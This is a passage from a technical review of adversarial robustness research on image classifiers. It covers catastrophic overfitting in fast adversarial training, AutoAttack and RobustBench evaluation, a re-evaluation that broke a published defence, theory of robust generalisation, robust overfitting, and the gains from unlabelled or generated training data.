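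*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports evidence that recovering from collapse matters more than the random start. The researchers trained a network with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever it collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while a run with random starts failed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

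Later remedies change the attack or the loss:

- GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at clean and perturbed images, which keeps the loss closer to linear.
- N-FGSM adds stronger noise and no longer clips the result to the budget.
- FGSM-MEP uses perturbations from earlier epochs (passes through the training data) to choose the starting point.

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) objects that some of the successful remedies, including gradient alignment, require much more computation, when FGSM training was meant to reduce it. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that existing methods still did not adequately explain the collapse.

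Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause of catastrophic overfitting in the network's weights. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved it every 100 batches, along with a running average of its recent weights. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. The table shows the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next one.

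| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means the two attacks point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but on the paths to collapsed weights, robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training has almost no tendency to bring them back. The cosine declines over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy falls, which gives a short warning,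 but measurements taken once per epoch miss it. A weak test can miss the collapse itself. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while the network was failing under ten-step PGD.

The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. Pan added this to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the reset, none of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. PGD training with weight averaging scored 50.49% and took about twice as long. The timing of the reset matters a great deal. In one run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by one epoch and lowered final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%.

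The evidence for the remedy is thin, since Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Pan's account also explains why training fails to correct the drift better than it explains what starts it. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the drift, because the average of its weights eventually drifts too. Random movement would largely cancel out in an average, so something must be pushing the weights persistently in one direction.

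### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein attributed many overestimates to badly chosen step sizes, unsuitable losses and a lack of variety among attacks. They designed AutoAttack so that the tester has nothing to tune. It consists of:

- **APGD-CE**, a version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows, returning to the best point found so far.
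- **Targeted APGD-DLR**, which uses the same search with a different loss and aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
- **Targeted FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- **Square Attack**, a random search that sees only the model's output scores and uses no gradients.

The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) avoids the scaling problem described above. In its untargeted form it is

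DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the right class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, give −0.5, and so do logits of 200, 100 and 0.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, and all but one had lower accuracy than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR, which shows how much the result can depend on the attack's loss function. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It is still in common use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause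 training data privacy* (2026) describes running it on 1,024 validation images per model.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, fixes the perturbation budget at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The organisers mark a result as unverified unless the entrants publish a paper and share their trained model. The rules exclude models that generally have zero gradients, give random outputs, or run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standard attack tests these reliably.

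AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a model that meets the rules. Croce and colleagues describe one such model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, but more than 10 points of the drop came from Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and so should not beat attacks that do. With 30 restarts of Square Attack, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, and the leaderboard also lists any lower figure that an outside tester obtains.

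Testers obtain such figures with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Developers can do this badly even when they try. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had all attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked on all 13, and the paper concluded that the process could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests that conclusion by asking language-model agents to break published image defences. Talluri reports that the best agent had a success rate of 75% on simplified exercises and 13% on real research code, while another model reached 54% and 21%. Agents have improved greatly since, so these rates probably understate what they can do now.

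### The collapse of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to need no adversarial training. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and collects predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and uses the third-highest remaining score for each class. This is meant to stop an attack from changing the final prediction by corrupting one layer's scores.

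The developers tested the defence with AutoAttack. They also showed that attacks with no limit on perturbation size, starting from a blank image, produced recognisable features of the target class. Robust models often have this property, and it suggested that the gradients were informative.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its released code. To check the original attack, they first altered the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of images, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness. They then built a stronger attack in stages, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

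| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plus transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus more draws, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack on CIFAR-10 improved most when the team replaced CrossMax with a plain average in a copy of the defence, computed perturbations on that copy and transferred them to the real defence. If CrossMax provided real robustness, those perturbations should have failed. Combining this attack with a second one based on APGD lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10.9%. The team used only 100 test images, but the resulting standard error of about three points is far too small to account for a 51-point fall.

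The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. It ran several attacks in succession and measured each attack's perturbation budget from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the final perturbations were up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug. For the corrected version, the team saved the adversarial images to disk and used a separate script to evaluate them against the original images and the original defence.

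### Checks on a robustness claim

A reader can check most claims without running any code:

- The claim should state the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. It should also be about the worst change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure the share of random perturbations that a model withstands, and a model can score well on that while still having adversarial examples.
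- Stronger attacks should do more damage. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of masked gradients: one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, random sampling that succeeds where gradients fail, and larger budgets that bring no more success. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall to zero.
- Someone should have attacked the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works, preferably someone other than its developers.
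- If the defence is random, the tester should average over more and more draws until accuracy stops falling.
- If the developer trained with a one-step attack, the final weights need a test with many PGD steps.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network of coupled artificial oscillators trained without adversarial examples. The oscillators start in random states, so the standard RobustBench protocol does not apply. The paper states its threat model clearly, uses a version of AutoAttack for random models, and adds Square Attack, transfer attacks and tests at increasing strength.

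Their evaluation still has weaknesses. The main test averages over 20 draws, whereas Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 against "Ensemble everything everywhere". The transferred examples come from an ordinary ResNet-50, which is a poor substitute for a network of oscillators. The best competing defence in their comparison, at 71.29%, cleans images with a diffusion model, and Talluri cites work in which defences of that type collapsed once testers computed the gradients correctly. An independent tester could start by computing perturbations on a copy of the network with fixed starting states and transferring them to the random version. Given what happened to earlier random defences, the reported 76.63% may be far above the true figure.

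## The gap between training inputs and new inputs

Adversarial training can make a network much more robust on its training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used PGD to adversarially train a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the network classified nearly all the training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly, so the attack caused most of the test errors.

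This difference in robust accuracy is the robust generalisation gap, or the new-input gap E₂ − E₁ from earlier. The gap was small on MNIST, where robust accuracy on test images was around 90%. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, may be too small to train an ordinary convolutional network robustly.

### Why robust accuracy can need more data

To study how much data robustness needs, they analysed an artificial problem with two classes. Each input has d coordinates, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is

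x = y·θ* + σg

Here θ* is a fixed, unknown vector, σ is the noise level, and g is a vector of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The inputs form two round clouds, centred on θ* and −θ*. θ* has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. σ is proportional to d^(1/4), so in high dimensions a single coordinate gives little information about the class.

One labelled example can still be enough for good ordinary accuracy. The learner sets w = yx and classifies each new input by the sign of w·x. For a new input of class +1, the signal adds d to this score. The noise adds a random term with standard deviation roughly σ²√d, because errors in different coordinates mostly cancel. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), the noise is well below d and the classifier is nearly always right.

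Under attack, the errors in w no longer cancel. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each coordinate of the input by up to ε can lower the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|, as in the earlier four-input example, and both signal and noise in w add to this sum. After one training example, w is mostly noise and the sum is about 0.8σd, so the attack outweighs the signal once ε exceeds about 1.25/σ. This limit shrinks as the dimension grows. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w to σ/√n. To withstand attacks of a fixed size ε, the learner must keep εσ/√n below a constant, so n must grow in proportion to ε²σ², and therefore to ε²√d.

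The table shows the results of this calculation for d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, when every coordinate of θ* is +1 or −1. The average score of a clean input of class +1 is 10,000 in every row.

| Training examples | Fall in score under attack | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,300 | below 0.01% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 9,800 | nearly 0% | about 44% |
| 10 | 7,500 | nearly 0% | below 0.5% |
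| 25 | 5,800 | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

A classifier that used θ* itself would lose only 5,000 points and would almost never fail. A robust classifier therefore exists, but one example does not contain enough information to find it. If the dimension rises 16-fold to 160,000 and σ doubles with d^(1/4), the learner needs four times as many examples to keep the attack's effect to the same share of the score. One example is still enough for clean inputs.

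Schmidt and colleagues proved bounds in both directions. Averaging gives a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, ε lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, and the learner has at least 64ε²√d examples. For smaller ε, one example is enough. The lower bound covers every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses, when nature draws θ* at random from a normal distribution. The expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if

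n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 ln d)

With this few examples, the learner can do almost no better under attack than a classifier that gives every input the same label, which has an error of 1/2.

The proof of the lower bound depends on how well θ* can be estimated from n examples. The best estimate has coordinates with a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is much less than σ². If every coordinate is below ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Given the training data, the perturbed inputs of the two classes then have the same distribution. The factor ln d appears because even the largest of the d coordinates must be below ε. The same perturbation for each class works against every learning algorithm, so adversarial examples in this model transfer between separately trained classifiers, as they do in practice.

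These bounds show how fast the required number of examples grows with dimension, but they don't predict how many images CIFAR-10 would need. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 1/4, the upper bound is 222 examples, while the lower bound is less than one and so rules nothing out. With the noise and budget used in the table, the lower bound does not exceed one example until the dimension is nearly four million. Schmidt and colleagues add that real images may be less noisy than the model's data, and that an algorithm with suitable built-in assumptions about images could learn from less data.

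Their experimental results were qualitatively consistent with the theorem. When they trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### The binary model and MNIST

In a contrasting model, every coordinate of the input is either +1 or −1, much like MNIST pixels, which are mostly close to black or white. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs. Each coordinate matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is proportional to d^(−1/4).

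Suppose d is 10,000 and τ is 0.1, so each pixel matches its class pattern 60% of the time. Two images of the same class then agree on 5,200 pixels on average, and two images of opposite classes on 4,800, with a standard deviation of about 50. One stored example is therefore enough to classify new images almost perfectly. But as in the Gaussian model, a linear classifier trained on this one example is fragile. A typical correct score is 400, and changing every pixel by ε can lower it by 10,000ε, so ε = 0.04 is enough to flip the answer.

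The binary data allow a simple defence that the Gaussian data do not. Before classifying an image, the learner replaces every positive value with +1 and every negative value with −1. This removes any change smaller than 1, so the one-example classifier keeps its clean accuracy at every budget below 1. Schmidt and colleagues proved that linear classifiers, which cannot perform this step, still need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, at the budgets where they can be robust.

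Building thresholds into the first layer of an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. Thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values spread over the whole range. Good robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on natural photographs.

The dependence on dimension also varies with the data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work showing that bounds on robust generalisation must depend on dimension unless the problem has additional structure. Yet *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports experiments with 1,000 MNIST training images in which inputs of 196 values produced a larger gap than inputs of 3,136. Those inputs are presumably the same digits at different sizes, so the extra pixels add almost nothing new to estimate, whereas every coordinate in the Gaussian model has its own unknown mean.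 Making the networks deeper or wider did not greatly enlarge the gap either.

### Robust overfitting

A shortage of data explains why a gap exists, but training for too long can also widen it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust error on the test images throughout training. They used ten-step PGD at 8/255 and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error continued to fall.

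They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, developers can usually train until training error is near zero without harming test accuracy. The table gives the lowest robust test error during training and the average over the last five epochs. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | ℓ∞, lowest | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, lowest | ℓ2, final |
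|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Rice and colleagues obtained the ImageNet results by continuing to train published models.

The timing suggested that the abrupt cut in the learning rate caused the rise in robust test error, so they tried several gentler schedules. These made the curves smoother, but robust test error still rose late in training, and its lowest value was always higher than with the abrupt cut. They also varied the width of the network. As width increased, both the lowest and the final robust test error eventually fell, but the final error was much higher than the lowest at every width.

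### Early stopping and the test set

The simplest remedy is to save the network regularly during training and keep the version with the lowest robust error. This early stopping matched most of the gains newer methods had reported. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, had a published robust error of 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, its error rose from a low of 44.1% to 50.6%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture and under the same 20-step attack. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES had come from comparing an early version of a TRADES network with a fully trained PGD network.

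Choosing a version of the network by its error on the test set is itself a form of leakage, because the test images then no longer count as new inputs. Among versions of equal quality, the developer will keep the one that happens to have the lowest error on those images, so the reported error will tend to be too low. The proper method is to choose the version using a separate validation set, then run the test set once.

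Rice and colleagues measured how much choosing a version by its test error mattered for a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet. They held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation. The version that did best on those images had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set, a difference of only 0.2 points. With 1,000 validation images, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is too large to rank versions of similar quality but easily small enough to detect a rise of eight points.

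Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalizing large weights gave a robust error of 53.0% or 55.2%, depending on the penalty. Cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, gave 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 49.1%. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on early stopping alone.

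### Hard images and memorised labels

Early stopping limits robust overfitting but doesn't explain why it happens. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attributed it to the training images that are hardest to fit. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack throughout training. Some of the hardest were ambiguous or mislabeled.

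They then trained networks on the 10,000 easiest images, 10,000 random ones or the 10,000 hardest, with equal numbers from each class. Under PGD training at 8/255, robust test error did not rise late in training for networks trained on the easy images. It did rise for those trained on the random images, and training on the hard images failed, with even worse overfitting. Ordinary training on the same hard images still gave useful clean accuracy, so the hard images did the most harm when combined with strong attacks.

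In a run on the full training set, the loss on easy images fell first. The loss on hard images fell fastest late in training, as robust test error was rising. This timing is weaker evidence than the experiment with subsets, because images with a high loss early on have the most room to improve later. However, adding progressively harder images to the training set improved robust accuracy when Liu and colleagues stopped training early.

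Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, proposed a reason why hard images do harm. The usual training target gives the correct class a probability of 100%. If an image already lies near the boundary between two classes, an attack may move it even closer, which makes a target of complete certainty unreasonable. The label is then in effect noisy, even if it is correct for the clean image, and the network memorises such labels late in training.

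Networks can memorize attacked training images. Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, and a network trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked versions of those images. PGD training did not converge on the random labels, but it did when the researchers began with clean images and gradually shifted the weight to attacked ones.

They also found that two separately trained networks largely agreed on which images were hard. The rank correlation was 0.85, so the networks put about 92% of all pairs of images in the same order. Difficulty is therefore mostly a property of the images. This fits the idea of unsuitable labels, but the networks would also agree if the images were hard for some other reason.

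Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises new predictions that differ from it. This discourages the network from becoming certain about an image late in training. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training method | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
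| PGD training | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| With label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| With self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 |
| With distillation and weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 |
| With temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |

Label smoothing, which lowers the target probability by the same amount for every image, removed little of the drop. Self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling, which adjust the targets image by image, removed most of it. This difference supports the view that some labels are much less suitable than others. The small differences among the last three methods mean little, particularly because Dong and colleagues used the test set to choose the "best" versions.

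### Instability during training

Another explanation concerns how much the trained network depends on any single training example. If replacing one example barely changes the result, the network cannot have fitted that example very closely, and its error on new inputs should be similar. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, used this idea to bound the expected gap in loss:

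gap ≤ L(2L_z ε + 2L/n) Σαₜ

Here n is the number of training examples and αₜ is the learning rate at step t. L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_z limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input. Ordinary training has only the second term in the brackets, which shrinks as n grows. The first term appears because a tiny change in the weights can alter which perturbation is worst. The gradient can then jump by up to 2L_z ε, so the weights of two nearly identical networks can move apart even when both train on the same example.

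As a rough comparison, if both constants are 1, then with 50,000 images and a budget of 8/255, the term from the attack is about 1,600 times as large as the ordinary one. The bound also grows with every training step, which is a reason to stop training early and reduce the learning rate. Xiao and colleagues showed that weight averaging improves stability too. But this is only an upper bound, so the actual gap could be small, and this version assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is false for deep networks. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, derived a similar dependence on budget and training time when several computers train together by exchanging information. They also assumed a convex loss, and their experiments used logistic regression.

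Dong and colleagues saw no robust overfitting at small budgets, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found it much milder at 2/255 than at larger budgets up to 8/255. All three explanations predict this result, because a larger budget makes images harder, labels less suitable and training less stable. The experiment with subsets distinguishes them better. The easy and random sets had the same number of images, budget and training schedule, yet only the random set produced overfitting. Instability can explain this only if the constants in the bound depend on the images, which they may well do. Liu and colleagues estimated an upper limit on how fast each network's output could change with its input. The limit was about six times as high after training on random images as on easy ones, and 39 times as high after training on hard ones.

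The explanations are therefore compatible. Hard images probably make the network learn a more irregular function, and long training gives it time to fit them. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) proved that the gap in adversarial training equals an ordinary gap plus a positive term due to the attack, called the adversary shift. This result applies to networks that minimise the training loss, so it explains the size of the gap better than the rise in test error late in training.

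Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that some networks have almost no robust training error and still generalise well, provided that the classes are far enough apart and the perturbation budget is small. The classes in CIFAR-10 are well separated, since images from different classes differ by at least 0.42 in some pixel value, many times the usual budget of 0.031. Even these networks have some gap between clean and robust test error. Shi and colleagues constructed them mathematically and did not show that gradient descent would find them.

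No remedy has eliminated robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes it as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. Adversarial distillation tries to transfer the greater robustness of large networks to small ones by training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large robust one. Bennouna and colleagues instead changed the training loss to account for the difference between a finite sample and the full data distribution. They report that their method largely avoids robust overfitting, with little extra computation.

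### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Even with robust overfitting, adversarial training normally leaves a network far more robust than ordinary training does. But with very little data and certain attacks, it can result in lower robust accuracy than ordinary training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, showed this for "directed attacks", which remove information about an object's true class without changing the class, for example by covering part of the object or darkening it.

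Their theorem uses a linear classifier with fewer training examples than dimensions. The first coordinate of each input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, so it determines the class perfectly. The remaining coordinates are random noise. An attacker can move the first coordinate towards the boundary by less than r/2, so the true class never changes. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the robust error is

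Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train) / φ ), with φ ≈ √((d − 1)/n) / (r/2 − ε_test)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the error rises steadily as the training budget ε_train increases. With r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50 and an attacker who can move the first coordinate by 4.5 at test time, ordinary training gives a robust error of about 2%. Training on the same attack raises it to about 31%.

Adversarial training has this effect because it moves every example closer to the boundary along the only useful coordinate. With 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the noise coordinates can separate the training set by chance, and the classifier relies on them more. The attack then changes fewer answers, but many more answers are wrong before the attack. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, robust accuracy requires more data than clean accuracy. In the comparison by Clarysse and colleagues, adversarial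 training gives lower robust accuracy than standard training.

The same pattern appeared in images. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against black masks of 2 by 2 pixels gave a higher robust error than ordinary training, but with more images it gave a lower one. When the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds and an attacker could brighten or darken the bird, adversarial training did harm with fewer than about 200 images and helped with more. Early stopping did not remove the harm, and a more thorough search for the worst mask during training increased it.

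The result does not automatically apply to the small ℓ∞ changes used in most robustness research, because those changes need not remove much information about the class. Clarysse and colleagues extended their theorem to small perturbations whose size is measured by the sum of the absolute changes. The extension works because the strongest attack of that type on their linear classifier also concentrates on the useful coordinate.

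## How much more training data helps

If a shortage of training images limits robustness, an adversarially trained network should fail most often on test images unlike those it was trained on, and adding suitable images should help. Evidence supports both predictions, but it also suggests that more images alone will not be enough.

### Blind spots in the training set

To find out whether protection fails where the training set is thin, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, measured how far each test image lies from the training images. Differences between raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two images show similar things, so they compared features, the values a network computes in one of its later layers. If h(x) stands for the features of image x, the distance is

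D(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

The sum runs over the k training images whose features are closest to those of x, and k was normally 5.

They then attacked the test images that adversarially trained networks had classified correctly. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), the attack tended to succeed more often as the distance grew. The trend was similar whether the features came from an ordinary network or a robust one, and on CIFAR-10 it held for k as high as 1,000.

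This correlation does not show that distance causes the failures. An unusual image may also lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a small perturbation could then change the network's answer however many similar images were in the training data.

The blind-spot attack tests the idea more directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced each MNIST image x with αx + β, on a scale where black is −0.5 and white is 0.5. An α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive β brightens the image. People can still read the digits easily, and the network's accuracy on them stayed above 98%. The altered image is therefore a new starting point for an ordinary attack rather than an adversarial example itself. The table shows how often that attack succeeded. The last column uses a budget reduced in proportion to the contrast.

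| α | β | Background (0 = black, 1 = white) | Success, budget 0.3 | Success, budget 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 99.95% | 99.95% |

All these success rates rise with the brightest value to which the attacker can raise a background pixel, which is the background value plus the budget. When this value is 0.30, the attack succeeds on 9.7% of images. At 0.32 it succeeds on 15.2%, at 0.35 on 75.2%, and at 0.40 on about 94%. A network that had learned to ignore pixels fainter than about 0.3 would behave this way. Ignoring those pixels works well when every background is black and the budget is 0.3, but on a grey background the same budget can raise pixels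 above that threshold.

On this reading, the network failed because its training set contained no grey backgrounds. But Zhang and colleagues found that the original and rescaled images had almost the same distribution of distances. So although the distance measure predicts failures among ordinary test images, it barely distinguishes the rescaled images, on which the network fails most, from the originals.

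They acknowledge that the attack goes beyond the threat model used in training, since the final image can differ from the original digit by more than 0.3. Even so, a small change in lighting or scanning could remove most of a deployed network's protection. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar change raised the attack's success rate from 6.4% to 62.6%.

An image can be missing from a training set and still be ordinary in the world. Sometimes this is because of how people collect the data. MNIST has white digits on black, for example, so it contains no pencil marks on grey paper. An image can also be missing by chance. If a certain kind of image makes up one in 50,000 of all natural images, a random training set of 50,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. If there are 10,000 such kinds, they account for a fifth of all images, and about 7% of new images will be of a kind the network has never seen.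 Being absent from the sample does not make these images improbable under the data distribution.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that no practical amount of training data could cover all the blind spots in a dataset as varied as CIFAR-10. Other researchers were already testing how much extra images would help.

### Unlabelled images

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that robustness should not need many of them, because it mainly requires the network's answer to stay the same near each image. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

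1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign a label, called a pseudo-label, to each unlabelled image.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets.

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the learner averages inputs multiplied by their labels, so imperfect pseudo-labels can be enough. If 80% of the pseudo-labels are right, the wrong ones reduce the signal to 60% of its full strength, but with enough inputs the average still points along the true class direction. Carmon and colleagues proved that in this model, all the extra examples needed for robustness can be unlabelled.

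For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came. They used a classifier to choose the 50,000 that best matched each class and removed any that were close to a test image. Robust self-training reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for an earlier network trained with TRADES on the labelled images alone and 57.4% for one that had first trained adversarially on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9% and 87.1% respectively. Adversarial training was still essential, because ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4% clean accuracy but zero accuracy under attack.

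SVHN includes 531,000 extra labelled images, which allowed a direct test of how much the labels matter. With a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels, so nearly all the benefit came from the images rather than the true labels. Another team independently tested unlabelled images on the same two datasets in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019).

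The returns diminish as the dataset grows. Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), going from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points. According to the same paper, the more images a researcher takes from a general collection, the less likely they are to show one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. However, Carmon and colleagues still saw a noticeable gain when only half of the extra images were relevant.

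### Images from generative models

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. Researchers turned to generative models, which can produce any number of new images. The most useful have been diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from images. They generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps.

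Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained a diffusion model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images alone. An ordinary classifier labelled its output, and the robust network then minimised

w · (worst-case loss on original images) + (1 − w) · (worst-case loss on generated images)

The weight w sets the balance between the two sources. Training applies PGD to the generated images just as it does to the original ones, so the synthetic data change the starting points of the attacks but not their budget. The method raised the best robust accuracy achieved without outside data from 57.14% to 66.10%, slightly above the 65.87% of the best earlier network trained with extra real images.

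This is surprising because the generator was trained on only the same 50,000 images and so had no further information about the world. It must have helped through its built-in assumptions about how images vary, which let it fill some of the gaps between training examples.

Even images generated from very crude assumptions help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from these distributions. Training on batches of 80% original and 20% generated images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points.

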